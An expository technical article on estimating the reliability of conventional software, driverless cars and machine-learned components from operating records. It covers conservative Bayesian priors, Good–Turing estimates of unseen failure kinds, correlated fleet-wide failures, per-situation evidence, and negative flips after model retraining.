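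In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, the driverless-car company. They consider forecasts from such models valuable for planning road tests, but they object to using the trend as a safety claim. As Littlewood argued about bug fixes, the latest update may have made the car worse, and the forecast won't reflect that until the next failure. They think a forecast might help to justify an assessor's prior belief, provided that somebody first removes the spurious events from the log and adds the missing ones. The model's "99% confidence" statements would also need a good track record, which researchers have rarely checked.

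California has since abandoned the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing with a driver now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This should remove many harmless events from the count, as the companies had asked. But the companies must now decide whether each takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution, and a malfunction wrongly classed as a precaution goes unreported. The same rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April, add reports on hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which depend less on judgements about the driver's motives.

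### What a usable log contains

Every failure record needs to include the exact software version that was running. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that some customers install a patch and others don't, so the supplier has to divide the operating hours between versions. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the date, time, place and cause of each failure, but none for the software version, so a reader can't tell from those reports alone which version was running when a failure occurred.

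*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse event reports filed with the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices with machine-learning functions. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the reports. Without data on how often people used each product, nobody can tell whether those products fail more, have more users or have manufacturers that report more conscientiously.

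None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. A model's accuracy can fall when it is used on a different group of patients, so an assessor needs to know where it was working. Salako and Muhammad's log for the car monitor records the conditions of each decision, such as daylight, dry road and speed band.

The log should record successes as well as failures, and the type of each failure. A category alone may be misleading. For example, in both reports that the medical database classed as deaths, the reporter did not attribute the death to the device.

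The record of each judged outcome should include the rule used to judge it, whether the judgement came from observation or simulation, and the original inputs. A US field trial of warning systems in connected cars recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later used the recordings to separate valid alerts from false and missed ones. With inputs like these, an assessor who distrusts the simulator can rerun the disputed cases in a better one.

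## Can other evidence reduce the hours needed?

An assessor usually has evidence about a component beyond its operating record. The supplier may have reviewed the design, proved parts of the code correct, tested it heavily or built similar products before. The rule of 3/p failure-free demands doesn't take this evidence into account, but Bayesian inference can include it in a prior belief, which the operating record then updates.

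With only two possibilities, the update takes one line. Suppose a program is either fault-free or faulty:

odds after the record = odds before × (chance of a clean record if fault-free ÷ chance of a clean record if faulty)

The chance of a clean record is 1 if the program is fault-free. If the program is faulty, the chance depends on how often it would fail, and the evidence rarely establishes that rate.

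Two assessors might both be 90% sure that a program is fault-free (odds of 9 to 1) but disagree about how often it would fail if it did have a fault. One assumes 1 demand in 100, the other 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the first assessor has almost no doubt left, because a program that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed by then. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands would have a 37% chance of showing no failures, so the second assessor's odds rise only to about 24 to 1, which leaves a 4% chance of a fault. Their results differ only because they assumed different failure rates for a faulty program, and neither has data on that rate.

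A full Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and analysts often choose a curve because it makes the algebra easy. The choice matters little when the record contains many failures. Zhao and colleagues warn in their 2020 study of road testing that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on assumptions the analyst did not mean to make.

### Searching for the worst prior

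Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this program has no faults". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, so the assessor uses a mathematical search to find the one that gives the least confidence in the program once the operating record is included, and reports that level of confidence. Anyone who accepts the stated beliefs and the statistical model should then be at least that confident.

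Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, applied this to programs that may be fault-free. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident of that, and the program has passed n demands. If it is faulty and fails with probability p, its chance of passing n demands is x = (1 − p)ⁿ, and its chance of passing 2n is x². The chance that it passes another n, given that it has passed the first n, is therefore

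[0.9 + 0.1x²] / [0.9 + 0.1x]

If p is tiny, x is close to 1 and the program will probably go on passing. If p is large, x is close to 0 and the program would already have failed, so a clean record suggests that the program is fault-free. The formula gives its lowest value, 97.4%, at x ≈ 0.487. For 3,000 demands, this corresponds to a program that fails about once in 4,200. Spreading the 10% of doubt over several values of p can't give a lower figure, because the average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x.

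An observer with no prior knowledge would give the program only an even chance of lasting as long again. To reach 97.4%, that observer would need a clean record 37 times as long as the period ahead. The same calculation for other beliefs gives these minimum chances:

| Belief that the program is fault-free | Passing another n demands | Passing another 10n demands |
|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 50% | 9% |
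| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Most of the 97% comes from the assessor's prior belief. Even without a record, an assessor who is 90% sure that a program is fault-free must give it at least a 90% chance of passing any number of demands. The clean record reduces the worst-case risk of failure over the next n demands from 10% to 2.6%. This is useful only if the assessor can justify the initial 90%.

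The worst prior also depends on the question. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst prior for predicting whether the program will pass another 10,000 includes a faulty program that fails about once in 14,000 demands. If the assessor reused that prior to ask whether the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, it would give 100% confidence, because both of its possible programs meet the target. The worst prior for this second question includes a faulty program that only just misses the target, and it gives 96% confidence. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst prior from a different question always errs towards optimism.

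### Fewer miles for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues start from a different belief, because nobody expects a driverless car to be free of faults. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose the developers aim for a rate a hundred times lower, and before any road testing the assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved it. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, because events such as a burst tyre are always possible.

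Under the 3/λ rule, the car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million miles with the 90% belief but 476 million with only a 10% belief, which is more than if the assessor had ignored the belief.

The saving comes from the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts 90% confident has to move from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, so the record only has to roughly double the odds. Completing 69 million miles without a fatality is weak evidence, since a car slightly worse than a human driver would have a 47% chance of doing it. With a starting confidence of 50%, the odds formula gives about 273 million miles, which saves almost nothing, and with 95% it gives zero.

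No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the developers' goal, because the assessor stated no belief about anything better. Fatalities also greatly increase the miles needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a record with 43 fatalities and a claim that the cars are 20% better than human drivers. The classical calculation needs about 5 billion miles, and theirs needs 79 billion. Nearly all of the 79 billion comes from the floor of one in 10¹⁵, so an assessor who uses that figure must be able to defend the floor. Under the worst prior, a good car would be almost as safe as the floor allows, and so would hardly ever produce 43 fatalities.

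The method is more practical for vehicles with modest reliability targets, such as farm machines in restricted areas. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim to be supported is one in 1,000, being 90% confident beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal reduces the failure-free miles required from 3,000 to fewer than 1,000.

### Deploying a few units first

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose "confidence bootstrapping", which uses such predictions to set the pace of deployment. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the operator starts with a small deployment and calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Safe operation raises the bound, and the operator can then expose more people to the system.

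Under the figures for a possibly fault-free program, an operator who runs ten units for a year without a failure has at least a 97.4% chance that ten units will run without failure for a second year. If they do, the record is 20 unit-years, so the operator can run 20 units in the third year with the same minimum chance of no failure. If the units keep running without failure, the operator can run 40 in the fourth year and 2,560 in the tenth. The chance of any failure across all these years is at most 10%, because a fault-free program never fails.

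This only limits the harm if the initial belief was sound. If the evidence justified a belief of only 50%, the guaranteed chance of a clean year would be 83%, and the fleet would still be doubling. The people near the first ten units also bear a risk that no operating record has yet reduced. That may be acceptable for ten units under close supervision, but the calculation can't be used to decide who should take the risk.

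### When outcomes are not independent

All of these results assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. Demands are independent if this equals the overall failure probability, but if it is higher, both failures and successes come in clusters. At the extreme, every outcome repeats the first, so a program with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of completing any number of demands without failure.

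A small doubt of this kind is enough to change the result. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to know whether it fails less than once in 10,000. Of the remaining 10%, half goes to the possibility that successive outcomes are positively correlated. In the worst case, confidence changes like this:

| Clean demands | Confidence if independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
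|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 98.2% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 87% |
| 500,000 | Almost 100% | 11% |

If the program failed independently about once in 100,000 demands, as the assessor hoped, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 demands without a failure, whereas a program that always repeated its first outcome would do so almost every time. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls to zero as clean demands accumulate if the assessor allows for any positive correlation between outcomes and has a smooth prior. Doubt about negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate, has almost no effect when the record is clean.

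A real assessor would not wait for half a million demands and then lose confidence. But more demands without a recorded failure don't rule out that the tests were too easy or that the checking program missed failures, so someone has to investigate those possibilities directly.

In a follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that confidence does not collapse if the program may be fault-free. A fault-free program remains a plausible explanation for a clean record however long the record grows, so confidence keeps rising, up to a ceiling. With a 90% belief that the program is fault-free and a 5% doubt about correlation, the ceiling is 0.9/0.95, or just under 95%.

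They also found that a few failures can eventually support more confidence than none. An isolated failure in a long record is evidence against the possibility that the program's outcomes never change, and once that possibility is ruled out, further successes add confidence again. Salako and Zhao treat a reactor protection system as possibly fault-free, but write that driverless-car software "cannot be expected to be fault-free", so the collapse remains a problem for cars.

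### Testing a neural network cell by cell

Besides using its operating record, engineers can test a learned component, often by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network changes its answer. A count of these doesn't give a failure probability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, point out that such tests don't account for the operational profile and may waste effort on inputs that rarely occur in use.

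Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the two. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network misclassifies inputs in each cell, and weight each estimate by the cell's probability in use:

probability of misclassification = Σ Q(cell) × w(cell)

This is the earlier sum for the probability of failure on demand, with inputs grouped into cells and w now a fraction between 0 and 1.

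Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the smallest distance between two points of different classes, here about 0.004, and make the cells narrower than that, so that each should have only one right answer. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's probability from the density of the collected data.
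3. Feed random points from each cell to the network and count the wrong answers.
4. Add up the weighted results.

The unweighted average over all cells is 0.30% and the weighted average is 0.49%. The weighted average is higher because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points lie, and this difference shows why the profile matters.

The estimate itself is harder to trust. The network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, more than three times the weighted figure, although the method assumes that the data represent the profile. Cells with no labelled data may be part of the reason. The method takes the network's own majority answer in such a cell as the truth, so a network that is consistently wrong there gets a perfect score. In two other sets of points, the gap was much wider for the sparse set (8.0% test error, 0.83% estimate)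 than for the dense one (0.79% and 0.52%), which fits this explanation.

Images are a bigger problem, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. If each value is divided into 250 intervals, an input with two values has 62,500 cells and one with ten has about 10²⁴. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each photograph to 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells. At nearly seven seconds per cell, that takes about 43 hours. They estimated a misclassification probability of 23% for these photographs and 3.7% for handwritten digits, but gave no confidence bound for either.

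In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues sample regions at random instead, which does give a bound. They applied this method to object detectors for a simulated underwater robot and a real ground vehicle. But their bound covers only sampling uncertainty, and they treat the errors in the estimated profile and in each region's result as negligible. For images, the estimated profile is probably the weakest part of the calculation.

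### Where would a 90% belief come from?

For conventional software, the belief at least has a clear meaning. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines "perfection" as never failing in a particular operating environment, and applies the term to software simple enough that it might achieve this. A reactor trip function that monitors one signal is a plausible candidate. Engineers can check its code against a specification, and could in principle find out how many similar functions turned out to be fault-free.

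The number is still hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a developer's past successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a 90% belief only after eight earlier systems have all succeeded, and someone must have confirmed each success. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to validate the theory that following a standard justifies confidence that software is free of faults, which can then support a conservative prediction. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call calculating confidence from listed doubts "very much a research topic" and expect a qualitative judgement in many cases.

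Without a full specification, it isn't clear what freedom from faults would mean for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. If it means never misclassifying a pedestrian, experience suggests that the network isn't fault-free. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors, and they use such results to justify assuming that a classifier is imperfect.

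The alternative is a belief that the network meets some target above zero. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing it on independent tests, robustness analyses, development records and experience with comparable systems. They accept that this evidence may not justify a single degree of belief, and recommend trying each defensible value. For the driverless car, lowering the value from 90% to 50% quadruples the miles needed, so trying several values could remove the whole saving.

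Dong and colleagues offer their cell method as a source of the prior knowledge that the road-testing calculation needs, but the error rates it has estimated so far are much too high for that. A network that misreads 1 handwritten digit in 27 gives no support for a belief in a rate of one fatal event per 10 billion miles. A single misread image need not cause an accident, but an argument that relies on this depends on how the rest of the car handles the error.

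In their road-testing example, Zhao and colleagues base the 90% belief on the rest of the car. They suggest backing up the learned driving software with a simpler safety subsystem that doesn't learn and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can specify and verify this subsystem by conventional methods. It is the most credible source of a strong belief, but that belief covers only the dangers the subsystem can detect. If the subsystem depends on a learned detector to detect pedestrians, verifying its braking logic gives no evidence about the pedestrians that the detector misses. If it uses its own radar, the belief covers whatever the radar can detect as an obstacle, and the assessor still needs evidence about every other way the car could kill someone.

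## Why can a long record miss the rare failures of learned systems?

A network that recognises pedestrians rarely comes with evidence that would justify a strong prior belief in its reliability, so the case for it depends heavily on its operating record. A failure-free record does put an upper limit on the rate of unseen failures. If a driving system covers 10 million miles without a failure, the zero-failure rule puts its failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile at 95% confidence. This limit applies to all kinds of failure combined, however many there are, as long as the version and the operational profile stay the same.

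Most long records contain some failures, and developers try to fix the cause of each. If they succeed, future reliability depends on the combined rate of the kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) describes the Good–Turing estimate of this rate, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

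To see why this works, suppose that failures of kind i arrive at random at a rate of λᵢ per mile. After t miles, that kind is still unseen with probability e^(−λᵢt), and it has appeared exactly once with probability λᵢt × e^(−λᵢt). Adding up over all kinds gives

expected rate of unseen kinds = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt)

expected number of kinds seen once = Σ λᵢt e^(−λᵢt)

The second sum is t times the first, so dividing the number of kinds seen once by t estimates the rate at which unseen kinds occur. This works without knowing how many kinds there are. If 40 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10 million miles, the estimate is 4 per million miles, or a new kind about every 250,000 miles. Because the count of 40 is subject to chance, the true figure could easily be 200,000 or 300,000. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses the same estimate to predict how many more inputs a software tester must try before finding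 something new.

The result depends on what counts as one kind of failure. If an analyst treats every incident as unique, every kind appears once and the estimate equals the overall failure rate, as if no fix ever helped. The estimate falls towards zero if the analyst groups all missed pedestrians together, because that kind then appears many times. A kind is most sensibly defined as all the failures that one fix would remove. In conventional software, these usually come from one fault that an engineer can find in the code. A neural network has no faulty line of code to find, so developers can learn which failures belong together only by retraining the network and testing it again.

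### Many rare kinds of failure

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds and the second's in 100,000. Each car drives a billion test miles, and its developers then fix every kind they have seen. The counts of kinds follow from the formulas above:

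| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Kinds never seen | Almost certainly none | About 99,000 |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two cars fail at the same rate during the test, so an assessor who looked only at that rate couldn't tell them apart. They differ in how often their failures repeat. For the second car, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful fixes lower the failure rate by 1%, and halving it would take about 69 billion miles.

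The bound that Bishop rescales comes from Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, and it limits the failure rate to N/(et) for N faults after a time t. It guarantees at least 27 million miles per surprise for the first car but only 27,000 for the second, which is worse than the second car's initial rate. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that in the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, testing and fixing don't change the failure rate at all.

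The classic evidence for rare faults in real software is a 1984 study by Ed Adams of IBM, covering nine of the company's most widely used products. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM charged by machine usage, so Adams knew how much the programs had run, which most fault data leave out. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise his results, averaged over the nine products:

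| Average years of use before the fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The pattern was nearly the same in all nine IBM products. The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures. Fixing all the other faults would make the software about 34 times as reliable, whereas the fixes to Koopman's second car achieved almost nothing. The rare faults become the main problem only once the common ones are fixed, when each remaining fault takes more than a thousand years of use to appear. Fixes can also do harm at that stage. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from a fault that somebody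 had introduced while trying to fix another one.

Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, believes that road traffic is closer to his second example. In such a "heavy-tailed" distribution, each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they make up much of the risk. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that many of these events are new combinations of ordinary things. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. When a construction worker holds a pole with the same sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data could contain plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs without this combination.

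This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide. A company could test it with the Good–Turing estimate if it sorted its incidents by kind, including harmless ones. His arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Retraining on yellow raincoats might also help with yellow safety vests, and then the tail would shrink faster than he suggests. But retraining sometimes fails even on the case it was meant for. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

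If developers can't find the rare kinds of surprise one by one, the car could instead try to detect unfamiliar situations, then slow down or request human help. In Koopman's second example, a car that safely handled 90% of its surprises this way would go 10 million miles between dangerous ones, compared with 1.01 million after a billion miles of testing and fixing. But Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not detect when it needs help.

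### When unseen inputs become common

An input that has been too rare to matter may suddenly become common. Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

Suppose that such a system misses half the people in yellow coats, and that 1 pedestrian in 100,000 wears one in dry weather but 1 in 50 does on a wet day. Rain then raises the share of pedestrians the system misses for this reason from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100.

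Engineers often deal with changed conditions by arguing that the new ones are close to the old. For example, a steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. For a neural network, someone has to show that similar inputs produce similar outputs, and often they don't. Koopman's slides include an adversarial example, a photograph of a car that a network no longer recognises after changes too small for a person to see. An operating record would seldom contain such an image, but blur and haze occur naturally, and experiments at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre showed that they also cause significant problems for a perception network. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that a reliability estimate for a network isn't convincing unless it includes evidence of robustness as well as the operational profile.

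### Ten thousand cars in one year

As Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, the errors of a trained network with fixed parameters are systematic, so every copy of that version makes the same mistake on the same input.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A network examines 12 camera images in a row, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. If the network missed the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of missing it in all 12 would be 1 in 10¹². But if the network misses signs with faded paint, it may miss the same sign in all 12 images. Other aircraft using the same version may also miss that sign when they taxi past.

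The same problem limits what we can learn from a large fleet in a short time. In a year, 10,000 cars provide 10,000 car-years of experience with hazards that each car meets separately, such as a child running out from between parked cars. But they provide only one year of experience with conditions that affect the whole fleet at once, such as an unusual winter, a new style of road marking or a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights.

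If a citywide power cut happens about once in ten years, a fleet of any size has a 90% chance of getting through a given year without one. To show with 95% confidence that fleet-wide events cause dangerous failures less than once in ten years, the operator would need 30 years without such a failure. Adding cars in the same city wouldn't shorten this period, and adding cities would shorten it only to the extent that their weather, roads and power supplies vary independently.

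Shared weaknesses also concentrate failures in time. Human drivers react to dead traffic lights in different ways. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in which 98% handle the lights correctly. The other 20 are in trouble at the same moment, perhaps while ambulances are trying to pass. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help cars that can't handle a situation on their own, and a power cut could leave much of the fleet needing help at once. A yearly average failure rate wouldn't show that a power cut could overwhelm the staff.

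### What an average hides

A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in one place or situation. Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded happened in one poor district, the Tenderloin. Without the miles driven in each district, nobody can tell whether the cars were more dangerous there or just drove there more.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a method that keeps separate evidence for each situation. Engineers divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The component then runs, perhaps in "shadow mode", where the system logs its outputs but doesn't act on them. Each success or failure counts towards the situation where it happened. If the system assigns 80% probability to one situation and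 20% to another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

With r successes and s failures in a situation, the method calculates

estimated chance of success = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The first formula extends the rule for a developer's past successes to include failures. The uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs.

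Herd and colleagues tested this on YOLOv12, an object detector, using 10,000 street photographs from a public dataset. These are some of their results for detecting people:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
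| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The foggy situation contains 22 of the 24,650 people in the sample, so the pooled figure would barely have moved even if the detector had missed all 22. Yet 22 people are enough to show a weakness, because a detector that finds 65% of people would find 5 or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 tries, as long as the 22 weren't all in the same few photographs. These aren't failure rates for real driving, since many of the people in the dataset are probably far away or partly hidden and the detector was not in service in any car. But they do show that a very precise pooled average can hide a serious weakness.

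Separate estimates also help when the operational profile changes, because an assessor can keep the estimates and change only their weights. In a town where fog at dawn or dusk accounted for a tenth of all encounters, the overall figure would fall from 65% to about 61%.

Dividing an operating record by situation leaves much less evidence for each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations. To claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands in every situation, a supplier needs about 3,000 failure-free demands in each. If a situation accounts for only 1 demand in 100,000, collecting those 3,000 would take about 300 million demands overall.

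A few mislabelled cases can also easily distort a small sample. Suppose the system mislabels 22 of the clear-daytime people, about half a percent of them, as foggy. If the detector found 14 of the 22, the estimate for fog rises from 25% to 43%. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.043, so the estimate gets worse but appears more reliable. Herd and colleagues consider the method robust to moderate mislabelling because the ranking of situations stayed the same in their tests, but an assessor who needs the actual rate in fog can't rely on the ranking.

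The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation is constant, but failures may cluster in a narrower condition, such as dark clothing at night. It gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence, and it can't account for a situation that nobody thought to define. If the log describes conditions in enough detail, the Good–Turing method can estimate how often the component will meet a new combination of conditions from the number of combinations seen only once, but it can't predict how the component will behave in them.

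### How different is conventional software?

Defenders of learned components can fairly reply that much of this applies to all software. Adams's data came from conventional programs with thousands of rare faults. Copies of a conventional program also share its faults, which is why Ariane 5's backup computer did not help. Conventional software lacks continuity too. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress gets too high.

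The differences between conventional and learned systems are of degree, but they are large. A conventional safety function usually has a narrow job and a few well-defined inputs, so engineers can list the awkward cases and test them. Koopman describes tests that feed robot software values such as infinity, or clock times that run backwards. In one test, a joint angle of infinity made a robot swing its arm round dangerously. An angle has only so many awkward values, and a tester can reuse the list on the next robot, but nobody has a comparable list for street scenes.

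Engineers can also find out much more about what a conventional program depends on. For example, clocks in many 32-bit Unix systems will overflow in 2038. In the exchange with Jones, Ladkin recommended testing with dates before and after such an event, which an engineer can do by setting the clock forward. For undocumented dependencies, an engineer can trace how the program uses clock values, or jam its GPS signal as the assessors did. These methods may miss some dependencies, but they give the engineer a way to search for them. An engineer can't search a pedestrian detector's parameters for the places where the network relies on people not wearing yellow.

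## What happens to the record when a model is retrained?

Suppose the maker of the temperature sensor fixes its overflowing error log with a patch that enlarges the memory buffer. An engineer can compare the old and new source code to find the few changed lines, then trace which functions use that buffer. The code that converts a voltage into a temperature doesn't use it, so the engineer has good reason to think that code's record still applies. This tracing, called change impact analysis, can miss things, but the engineer at least knows where to start looking.

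Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector find that it misses people in yellow coats, so they retrain it on photographs of such people. Retraining adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on these photographs, but the same parameters also help to detect children and cyclists. Engineers who compare the parameters before and after retraining will see millions of small changes, but they cannot tell from these whether the network still detects cyclists as before.

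Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because developers can't do a fine-grained impact analysis. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a study of robots that keep learning after release, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) likewise write that "a retrained skill carries no changelog". The lack of such an analysis matters because measurements show that retraining often noticeably affects behaviour beyond its target.

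### Right before, wrong now

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose that a version with 95% accuracy gives way to one with 96%, and that 2% of all inputs flip from right to wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs, the results are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

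The new version corrects 300 mistakes and introduces 200. Half of its 400 errors are therefore on inputs that the old version handled correctly, which the accuracy figures don't show. A customer who never encounters those 200 inputs sees only the improvement. If those inputs make up a fifth of another customer's demands, the new version fails that customer at least 20% of the time.

Even a small flip rate is high compared with the failure rates that a long record can support. A supplier with 3,000 failure-free demands on the old version can claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and a flip rate of 2% is twenty times that.

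*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an early study of the problem, compared the mistakes of image classifiers. Two copies of one network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, both scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would leave accuracy unchanged but produce negative flips, where the old copy was right and the new one is wrong, on 5.2% of the images. Developers who retrain from the existing parameters should see fewer negative flips, since the new version starts as a copy of the old one.

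Developers can also train a new model to avoid flips. Yan and colleagues penalised a new network for differing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty where the old one had been right. This reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new network's overall error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced negative flips to 1.7% but required about 16 times as many parameters. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when developers add new categories, and that they can affect answers the old version gave with high confidence. No method in either paper eliminates flips.

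### Flips in language models

Language models are harder to compare because the same model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Researchers therefore ask each question repeatedly and look for changes in the success rate that chance is unlikely to explain. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 exam questions to two pairs of small open models, ten times each. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points.

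| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Exam questions | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Exam questions | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
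| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Some questions got reliably worse in every row, including the six where the average rose. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, they found essentially no reliable changes, so chance can't explain their figures. Cacioli's evidence is weaker, and the number of Qwen questions that got worse was within the range that shuffling produced.

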